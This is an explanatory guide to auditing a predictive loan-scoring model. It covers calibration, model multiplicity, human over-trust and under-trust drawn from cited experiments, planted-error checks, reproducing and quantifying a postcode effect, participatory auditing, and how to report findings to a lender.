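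To check calibration, an auditor groups past borrowers by score and compares each group's average score with the share who repaid. If only 80% of borrowers who scored around 0.9 repaid, that group's scores are too high. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so perhaps nobody has ever tested whether a score like Ana's is accurate.

A model can also be calibrated overall but not for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 borrowers score 0.8 and 800 of them repay. If 200 of the borrowers are new arrivals to the country and 140 of those repay, the repayment rate is 70% for new arrivals and 82.5% for everyone else. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If 90% of applicants repay, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate applicants who will repay from those who won't.

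Even a calibrated score depends on which model the lender chose. Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose the lender had trained its model without the postcode, and the constant had been −1.18 instead of −1.0. Ana's z would then be 0.32 and her score 0.579, and she would get the loan. Both scores could be well calibrated, because the original averages over people who share her finances and postcode, while the alternative averages over people who share her finances wherever they live.

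Overall accuracy doesn't show such disagreements. Two models can each classify 850 of 1,000 people correctly and still disagree on 100 of them, in which case each is right on 50 of those 100. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, trained two models to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. One left out marital status, the most important feature, yet its accuracy was 83%, compared with 84% for the full model. Those accuracies are consistent with the models disagreeing on anywhere from 1% to 33% of people.

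Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). In a dataset of Florida defendants, one model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one of the nearly best models gave a different prediction from the best one.

An auditor with the training data can run a similar check by retraining the model ten times on slightly different samples of the records. If all ten versions approve Ben but only four approve Ana, her refusal depends heavily on which records happened to be sampled, and the lender shouldn't present it as a firm finding about her.

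### Taking a few right answers as proof of a good model

Suppose an auditor tries five cases with known outcomes and the model gets them all right. A model with 95% accuracy does this 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a model with 80% accuracy does it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The result favours the better model by only 2.4 to 1. An auditor who considered the two models equally likely beforehand should now be 70% sure that this is the better one.

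Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the stronger model would take 18 right answers in a row. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence, because the weaker model is four times as likely to give one (20% against 5%), so one mistake cancels about eight right answers.

These odds assume that the auditor drew the cases at random. People trying out a model tend to enter clear cases, which even a poor model gets right. If the better model classifies 99% of applicants like Ben correctly and the worse one 98%, five correct answers favour the better model by 1.05 to 1. Testing five versions of Ana's row with slightly different incomes is also closer to running one test than five. Even with random cases, if 90% of borrowers repay, a rule that approves everybody will be right about all five borrowers 59% of the time.

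### Accumulated trust in an audit of search results

Trust can also grow during an audit. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine for a copy of English Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", participants first saw results from a keyword-matching program, few of which were relevant. They then saw results from a neural network, which were much better and mostly biographies.

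For the last task, the researchers planted an error in the neural network's results by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and preview text of a biography. This lifted the biography from 17th place into the top five for the query "Tylenol". Although only five results were on the screen, participants initially accepted the ranking as genuine. They began to doubt the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely at individual results.

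Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in the network during the earlier tasks. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that saw the planted page without first seeing the good results. Participants might have missed the page anyway, since there was only one and their time was limited.

In most experiments on over-trust, people use a model to make decisions. The workshop participants were doing an audit, though of search results rather than loan decisions. They knew their job was to look for problems, and they still didn't examine each result. An auditor who has just read 30 sensible loan decisions should therefore apply the same written checks to the 31st.

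### Taking a plausible explanation as proof of a right answer

People often think they understand a complex system better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding or performance.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people without technical training. In a supervised study of 40 people and an online study of 107, participants used SHAP explanations of individual loan predictions to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

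Technical training alone does not prevent the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, to look for common faults in data and models, and surveyed another 197. They concluded that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This study is closer to auditing than most because the participants were checking a model instead of deciding cases.

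In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. They gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle without help, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
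|---|---|---|
| Without help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident. Explanations don't always raise confidence, though. In an experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), help from an AI slightly increased people's confidence, but adding explanations didn't increase it further.

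Cohen and colleagues also found a task in which explanations reduced over-trust. They gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, with answers from an AI that was right about six of the ten. They divided the participants equally among four displays.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
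| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Theirs was the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. (The paper gives identical test statistics for the differences in correction and in accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.)

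The result was probably better because a reader can check a logical argument against the question. In a separate test of 100 people on the visual puzzles, participants with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, although the differences between displays were not statistically significant. A loan explanation is more like the puzzles because it is harder to check. Ana can read that her postcode contributed −0.42 to her score, but she can't tell from that figure whether she would have repaid the loan.

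### When a visible formula hides a mistake

If explanations are unreliable, showing people the whole model may be safer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but some participants also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features.

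The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula were less likely to correct this mistake than people who couldn't. This result held in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants and New York prices, and in the second, with 750 participants and prices a tenth as high. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model made better estimates than those with one.

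Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual flat. But the participants were estimating prices, not auditing a classifier, and a visible formula can help an auditor find faults. The researchers used it this way themselves when they saw how much it added for each bathroom and chose flats that would expose the problem. An auditor can likewise use a formula to design tests, but should put it aside when judging individual cases.

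### Why an edit form is not enough

Liu and colleagues tested whether people would rely less on wrong predictions if they could edit the inputs. They recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. Two of the tasks used tables of data about American defendants. In one, participants predicted whether each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether each would reoffend within two years. Some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed, while others saw a fixed display or had no help.

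The researchers trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over. Participants judged ten defendants from that age range and ten younger ones, who were out-of-distribution for the model. On the cases shown to people without help, the model was 68.4% accurate for the older group and 55.0% accurate for the younger group.

Editing didn't reduce agreement with wrong predictions or improve accuracy in any of the tasks, but in the two tasks about defendants, people found the help more useful when they could edit. The defendants' age made more difference than editing in the pretrial task, where participants were less likely to agree with the model's mistakes about younger defendants than about older ones. They were about as accurate as the model for the younger group, partly because the model had become less accurate.

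Participants who had used the editor were also more likely to name age as important to their decisions in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues worry that editing may reinforce people's biases, which is a real danger when someone is deciding about a defendant. An auditor looking for discrimination does need to pay attention to these characteristics, but should still test other features.

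The experiment shows that an edit form by itself doesn't prevent over-trust. It doesn't show that paired tests don't work, because the participants were judging defendants, not the model, and nobody had given them a plan for their edits. In a pilot study with 15 people, some participants used the editor only when prompted, while others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." An auditor therefore needs to know what each edit is supposed to test.

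### Judging the case first

Several remedies have some experimental support. The simplest is to judge a case before seeing the prediction, as auditors should already do with sampled cases. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the flats before they saw the model. This time, people who saw the model's formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. This suggests that judging first helps, but doesn't prove it, because other parts of the procedure had also changed since the earlier experiments.

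Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made a more direct comparison in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment with 199 people, one design required people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they requested it. As a group, these designs reduced over-trust compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an audit team shouldn't choose its interface by user preference.

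Judging first can also make people stubborn. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. This is a smaller problem in an audit because the auditor can record the disagreement and check the file later.

### Showing how often the model is wrong about similar cases

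Zhang and colleagues tested a message about how far to trust each prediction. It stated that the prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar individuals, where N was the model's confidence, rounded. The researchers had checked that this confidence matched the real outcomes. In the experiment, 72 people made 40 income predictions each, and half of the participants saw the message.

Without the message, people relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. With it, they were much more likely to follow the model when its confidence was above 80%, as they should if their trust is well placed. Another nine people saw bars based on Shapley values instead, and their reliance didn't rise with the model's confidence. Because the group was so small, this is weak evidence against the bars.

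The message didn't make people's final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model was right 75% of the time, but both tended to be wrong on the same cases. A person who correctly distrusts a prediction still needs a better answer to replace it. An auditor has less need for a better answer, because knowing which predictions are doubtful is enough to decide which files to check.

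An interface for the loan model could also report observed outcomes. Suppose the lender had made test loans to 40 refused applicants with scores from 0.45 to 0.50, and 19 had repaid. Ana's refusal would look much less certain if the interface showed "19 of 40 similar applicants repaid" instead of "refuse". It should also show that, with so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 33% to 63%.

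### Warning about unusual cases

In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some of the 800 participants a warning when a flat had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked them to take the unusual layout into account. The warning helped people correct the model's mistakes and essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

The researchers knew in advance which flats were odd, whereas an audit interface has to detect unusual rows itself. It can easily flag a debt ratio above any in the training data. Strange combinations of ordinary values are harder to detect, and the prediction for an ordinary row can still be wrong. The interface therefore shouldn't present the lack of a warning as a sign that a prediction is safe.

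### Planting known errors

The planted page in the search workshops revealed a lapse participants hadn't noticed in themselves. An audit team could plant more errors to estimate how many mistakes its members miss. Suppose the organiser adds ten faulty cases to a set of 200, and the auditor catches six of them along with nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the auditor has found about 60% of them, so there are probably about 15 in all.

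Ten planted cases give a rough estimate. The auditor's true detection rate could be from 31% to 83%, which would put the total number of errors between about 11 and 29. The estimated total will also be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. The organiser should keep a list of the planted cases and remove them before anyone calculates the model's error rate.

This method measures over-trust, but the workshops don't show that it reduces over-trust. Participants reflected on the system's weaknesses after the researchers revealed the planted page, but nobody tested whether they searched more carefully afterwards.

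### Predicting the result before each edit

Writing down the expected decision before each edit helps, as the heartbeat study suggested. Suppose the auditor expects the lender to refuse Ben if his debt ratio doubles from 20% to 40%. His z falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and his score to 0.881, so the lender still approves him. The auditor has learned that Ben is further from the threshold than they thought.

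Auditors can also use their written predictions to test how well they understand the model. An auditor who predicts only 12 of 20 decisions correctly doesn't yet understand the model well enough to explain it, however clear its explanations seem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured understanding similarly, by asking people to guess a model's output. People guessed best when they could see a formula with only two features.

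But being able to predict the model didn't help those people catch its mistakes. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before giving their own, and accurately guessing an inflated price may have raised their own estimate. Before each edit, an auditor should therefore write down both what they expect the model to do and what it ought to do. No experiment described here tested this pair of questions, but answering them takes little effort and keeps the auditor from treating a correct prediction of the model's output as a sign that the output is right.

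### Dismissing a sound model over one odd case

The opposite mistake is to reject a good model after seeing it fail once. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human. For this reason, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their oddest flats at the end of each of their first three experiments.

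Trusting a model too little can lead people to make worse predictions. For the ordinary flats in the first two experiments, people who adjusted the model's predictions made larger errors on average than the model did. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were more accurate than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate.

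Before dismissing a model, an auditor should ask whether a sound model could have made the same mistake. A model with 95% accuracy has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 random cases. If Ben defaults, his score of 0.953 wasn't necessarily wrong, since about 1 in 21 borrowers with that score would be expected to default. An error the auditor went looking for is even weaker evidence of the overall error rate.

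A single case can prove a fault if it breaks a rule that should always hold. A loan system that reads an applicant's income of £45,000 as £45 million is faulty, however many other decisions it gets right. So is a model that raises a patient's predicted survival without a transplant when cancer is added to their record. An auditor can report such cases without knowing the error rate.

An auditor should also compare the model with whatever would replace it. If the model wrongly refuses 6% of good applicants and the lender's staff would wrongly refuse 12%, abandoning the model after one bad refusal would double the number of good applicants refused. The lender could avoid this by correcting that applicant's decision and keeping the model.

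## From single cases to a reported finding

A lender can't correct a wrong refusal, or the fault behind it, until someone describes the problem precisely enough for its staff to reproduce it. After getting an odd result on a form, the auditor has to repeat it, work out which condition produces it, estimate how many people it affects, compare it with a stated standard, and let the operator (the organisation that runs the system) reply.

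### Recording and repeating the case

Suppose Ana tells an auditor that the lender refused her but gave a loan to her friend Cara, who earns about the same. The auditor enters Ana's row and also gets a refusal. The auditor should save the log entry for that submission, with its exact values, time and model version. If the complaint gives Ana's income only as "45 to 50 thousand", an employee who tries 48 thousand will see an approval and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

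The version matters because findings go out of date. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on auditing whether AI systems keep working acceptably when conditions change. They note that a change in the deployed model or its incoming data can make earlier results less representative. They say a claim should identify the system or component, the test conditions and the criterion for an acceptable result. "The loan system is unfair" lacks most of this. A better claim would be that version 4.2 refuses Ana's row in postcode B and approves it elsewhere, although the lender promises to ignore addresses.

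Next, a colleague should try to reproduce the result using only the written note. If the colleague gets a different answer, either the note is incomplete or the system gives different results for identical rows. A result that nobody can reproduce should stay in the log, because the fault may affect only some submissions. However, the auditor can claim only that it happened once.

### Finding the condition that matters

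Cara lives outside postcode B, earns 47 thousand, has a debt ratio of 25% and has spent 5 years in her job. Neither woman has a prior default. Cara scores 0.756, but her row differs from Ana's in four ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the postcode explains the two decisions. The auditor can copy Cara's values into Ana's row one at a time.

| Value copied from Cara | Sum z | Score | Decision |
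|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.475 | refuse |
| Income of 47 thousand | −0.02 | 0.495 | refuse |
| Debt ratio of 25% | 0.15 | 0.537 | approve |
| 5 years in the job | 0.20 | 0.550 | approve |
| Address outside postcode B | 0.50 | 0.622 | approve |

Any one of three changes would get Ana her loan. Cara would keep hers even if she moved to postcode B, where her score would be 0.629. The auditor can therefore report that the address decides the outcome for someone with Ana's finances, but not that the lender treated the two women differently because of their addresses. The postcode deserves further testing because it is the one difference the lender may have no right to use.

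It also helps to find the simplest row that shows the problem. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and zeros for everything else scores 0.550 outside postcode B and 0.401 inside it. The lender's engineers can check that pair by hand in a minute. Ana's row should stay in the report too, because nobody can dismiss her as an invented applicant.

### Estimating the frequency and naming the standard

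Suppose 15,000 people from postcode B applied last year, and the lender lets the auditor draw 400 of them at random. The auditor first resubmits the 400 rows unchanged, and every score matches the lender's records. The auditor then changes the postcode in each row from B to a different one. This turns 36 refusals into approvals and no approvals into refusals.

The affected share is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 12.2%, or roughly 990 to 1,830 of last year's applicants from postcode B. If the system had refused 160 of the 400, the auditor could also say that 22.5% of refusals were due to the postcode. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "22.5%" without "of refusals" will think the problem is two and a half times as common as it is.

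To conclude from either figure that the lender did something wrong, the auditor needs a standard, preferably one chosen before the tests, because it is easy to find a standard that a system fails once the results are in. Suppose the lender promises in its published policy that an applicant's address doesn't affect the decision. Any effect of the postcode then breaches the policy. If the standard were instead a ban on unjustified disadvantage to an ethnic group, the auditor would also need to know who lives in postcode B and what justification the lender offers.

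### A model report on the postcode effect

With these invented results, the core of the report fits in a table.

| Step | What the auditor did and found | What the auditor can now claim |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Entered Ana's row on 3 March at 10:15. Version 4.2 scored it 0.475 and refused the loan. | The system gave this answer once. |
| Repeat | Two people submitted the row 20 times over two days and always got 0.475. | The answer is stable for this row and version, as far as 20 repeats can show. |
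| Vary | Changed only the postcode. The score rose to 0.622 and the system approved the loan. | With Ana's other details, the postcode decides the outcome. |
| Sample | Changed the postcode in 400 randomly drawn rows from postcode B. 36 refusals became approvals. | The postcode decides the outcome for about 9% of last year's applicants from postcode B (6.6% to 12.2%). |
| Compare with the standard | Found a published promise that addresses don't affect decisions. | The system breaches the lender's own policy. |
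| Hear the operator | Sent the lender the rows and the calculation, and published its reply. | The finding has survived a check by the people best placed to refute it, or the auditor has corrected it. |

The report could open with "Version 4.2 refused 36 of 400 randomly chosen applicants from postcode B whom it would have approved at another address." The auditor collected no data on ethnicity, so the report shouldn't open with "The lender discriminates against ethnic minorities."

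The lender might reply that people in postcode B miss more payments. That could matter under a standard that allowed justified uses of an address, but it doesn't excuse breaking a promise to ignore addresses. If the lender says the form runs an outdated model, the 400 matching scores are good evidence against this, as long as the records come from the current version.

Some replies should change the report. Suppose the lender shows that its staff overruled the model and approved 10 of the 36 applicants. The finding about the model stands, but only 26 people in the sample (6.5%) were denied a loan because of their postcode.

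### What people without AI expertise contribute

A specialist might never have heard Ana's complaint. The 17 people who audited SPARRA and the School Attachment Monitor included patient representatives, teachers and parents. The Monitor is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with the adults who care for them. In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) report that the participants named impacts that existing lists of AI risks and harms don't cover.

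Participants found it harder to measure those impacts, but according to the University of Glasgow, they responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of measures others used. An organiser could therefore ask a participant who worries about postcodes to choose between counting changed decisions and comparing refusal rates, instead of asking them to invent a measure.

The participants also wanted to record both benefits and harms, and asked for a third option for impacts that fit neither pass nor fail. The third option is sensible, but the form should require auditors to give a reason for choosing it. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether the sample was too small, the system helps some people and harms others, or the auditors disagree about the standard.

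O'Hara and colleagues use the word "event" instead of "harm" in their methodology because people disagree about what counts as a harm. Auditors can assess each event's likelihood, its size and whether it is good or bad. For the postcode effect, the likelihood is about 9%, the size is the loss of a loan, and the event is bad for the applicant. The methodology is at an early stage, and O'Hara and colleagues have yet to test it across different fields.

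Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, studied a larger group, 110 people. Each assessed up to three of 13 written scenarios about public-sector AI, such as a system for allocating public housing. They judged descriptions without querying any models, so the study shows how well people anticipate problems rather than how well they find them in a working system.

In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group the researchers had listed as at risk, but on average they named only about half of the listed groups. They usually recognised risks related to race and national origin, but missed age in more than half of the cases where the researchers considered it relevant, and parental status in about 70%. The researchers' lists are judgements too, so some of these gaps may be reasonable disagreements. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving auditors a checklist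 of affected communities, which would be a simple way to remind them of groups they might overlook, such as older applicants or parents.

Participants' risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of severity in the researchers' own ratings. About 37% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between people, some of whom consistently saw more risk. A single volunteer's "high risk" is therefore hard to interpret without that person's other ratings. All participants had also seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about inequality.

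### Marking loan decisions as fair or unfair

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, had 388 people inspect a model trained on real loan decisions. Participants spent 20 minutes with 300 applications. They could mark each decision as fair or unfair and change the model's weight for each feature.

The model was biased against foreigners, whose approval rate was 0.718 times that of citizens. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Participants marked as unfair 24% of the decisions they judged for foreigners, compared with 16% for citizens. Even so, many said afterwards that they had found no systematic errors.

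About two-thirds of the "unfair" marks concerned loans the model had approved. Participants often judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan, so some probably thought the model should have refused these loans. An organiser who read every mark as a wrongful refusal would misunderstand most of them. The form should ask what the decision ought to have been, and why.

Nakao and colleagues then applied the new weights that 230 of the participants had suggested. When they averaged everyone's suggestions, the ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the threshold. When they applied each person's suggestions separately, 115 sets improved the ratio and 115 worsened it. The improvements were about twice as large as the deteriorations, which helps explain why the averaged suggestions raised the ratio. The two groups differed in the weight they gave to features including the applicant's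 credit risk and the type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, so people may have changed the bias without meaning to.

The earlier work had measured fairness in only one way and for one characteristic. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) extended it to seven measures and three characteristics, using a boosted-tree model. In the first study, 58 people marked decisions without seeing the effect of their marks. In the second, 66 people saw two fairness measures update after each mark and could undo their last mark. The researchers reversed the outcome of every application that someone had marked as unfair, added the application to the training data with its new outcome and retrained the model.

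The table shows the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, before and after retraining on everyone's "unfair" marks. A value of 1 means all groups have the same approval rate.

| Characteristic | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.85 to 0.83 |
| Marital status | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Age | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.68 to 0.63 |

The changes were small, and in the second study two of the three were for the worse. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 66.6% to 65.0% in the first study and from 69.9% to 69.2% in the second. The studies used different training data, so their results don't show whether seeing the measures helped or hindered people.

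Participants also disagreed about what fairness means. In the second study, 31 of the 66 thought the system should treat people the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 thought it should not disproportionately disadvantage protected groups. Another 9 wanted similar people to get similar treatment. These standards can conflict, because a system that gives the same answer to everyone with the same finances can still disadvantage a group with lower average incomes.

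Retraining hides such disagreements because a reversed outcome doesn't record why someone objected. Someone might mark a loan approval as unfair because the model considered gender, yet still think the applicant should get the loan. For an audit, these marks are more useful as leads to test than as corrections to feed into the model.

### Combining reports from many auditors

Reports from volunteers show that a problem exists, but counting them doesn't show how common it is. Suppose one fault affects 900 applicants, of whom 2% complain, and another affects 100, of whom 30% complain. The organiser receives 18 reports of the first fault and 30 of the second, although the first is nine times as common. People also choose which cases to examine. Nakao's participants chose which applications to open, so the share of their marks that were "unfair" doesn't estimate the share of all decisions that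 were unfair.

Duplicate reports distort the count further. Taka and colleagues didn't randomise the order of the applications, and many participants marked the same ones. Thirty reports about one row are one case, so the organiser should first merge reports with identical rows. The organiser should then group the remaining cases by the condition people suspect, such as the postcode or a missing job history. An auditor can rerun a few cases from each group and use a random sample to estimate how common the confirmed problems are.

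Majority voting is a poor way to combine reports. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in testing their AI products. One practitioner explained that a team would discard the answers of someone who always contradicts everyone else in ordinary crowdsourced work. In an audit, that person may be the only one who recognises the harm.

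Whether a vote makes sense depends on the claim. If one volunteer says that changing the postcode reverses a refusal and 39 others doubt it, the organiser can check by submitting the two rows. If the 40 disagree about whether a lender may use postcodes, no test will settle it. The report should give how many people took each side and why, and whether the people most affected took a different view from the rest.

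An organiser who wants to estimate an error rate from volunteers' judgements has to assign the cases at random. For example, 60 people could judge ten loans each, with three people assigned to every loan. That gives 600 judgements but only 200 loans, so the confidence interval for the error rate must use a sample size of 200. The extra judgements show how often people disagree about the same loan.

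One of Deng's interviewees asked how many reports are enough. Two groups working separately can get a rough answer from the overlap between their lists of problems, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one group finds 12 distinct problems, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the groups have found 16, so about four remain to be found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious problems first.

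### Getting a company to act

All 12 practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner, who could offer only "a complex story", that this was distracting and counterproductive. But another practitioner said that users' bad experiences motivate business owners far better than numbers do. An auditor should therefore report both cases and numbers, as the model report does with Ana's case and the 9%.

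Companies don't always act on good evidence. Eight of the 12 said that companies prioritise problems raised by some groups of users over others. One attributed this to users' "yelling power", and expected a complaint from researchers at a major institution to get priority over one from a single user at a community college. Another said that a team can't get money to test a product with a marginalised group until it has large-scale evidence of a problem, but can't collect that evidence without the money. A small stratified sample could help, since it costs much less than a full study and still produces a numerical estimate.

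The interviewees were enthusiasts, mostly at large American companies, and few of them worked with tabular data. Their colleagues may be harder to persuade, and a lender may face different pressures than a company that runs an image search. In the more recent survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 128 practitioners rated 43 requirements for robustness audits, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. That shows support for the requirements, but nobody has yet tested whether they work in real audits.

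Six of Deng's interviewees worried about publicity. One described users who looked for the worst possible output and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it to the company. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only if the company misses a deadline for fixing it. This gives the company warning and keeps some pressure on it, but the delay harms applicants. If the postcode decides about 1,350 refusals a year, roughly 330 more would occur during a 90-day deadline. The auditor could ask the lender to have staff review refusals from postcode B during that period.

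Once the lender announces a fix, the auditor should repeat the postcode test on the same 400 rows and on a fresh sample, in case the lender corrected only the cases in the report. The auditor should also resubmit the 36 original rows with their real addresses and ask about any the system still refuses, because the lender may have lowered every applicant's score a little or replaced the postcode with another feature that identifies the same people, such as their bank branch.
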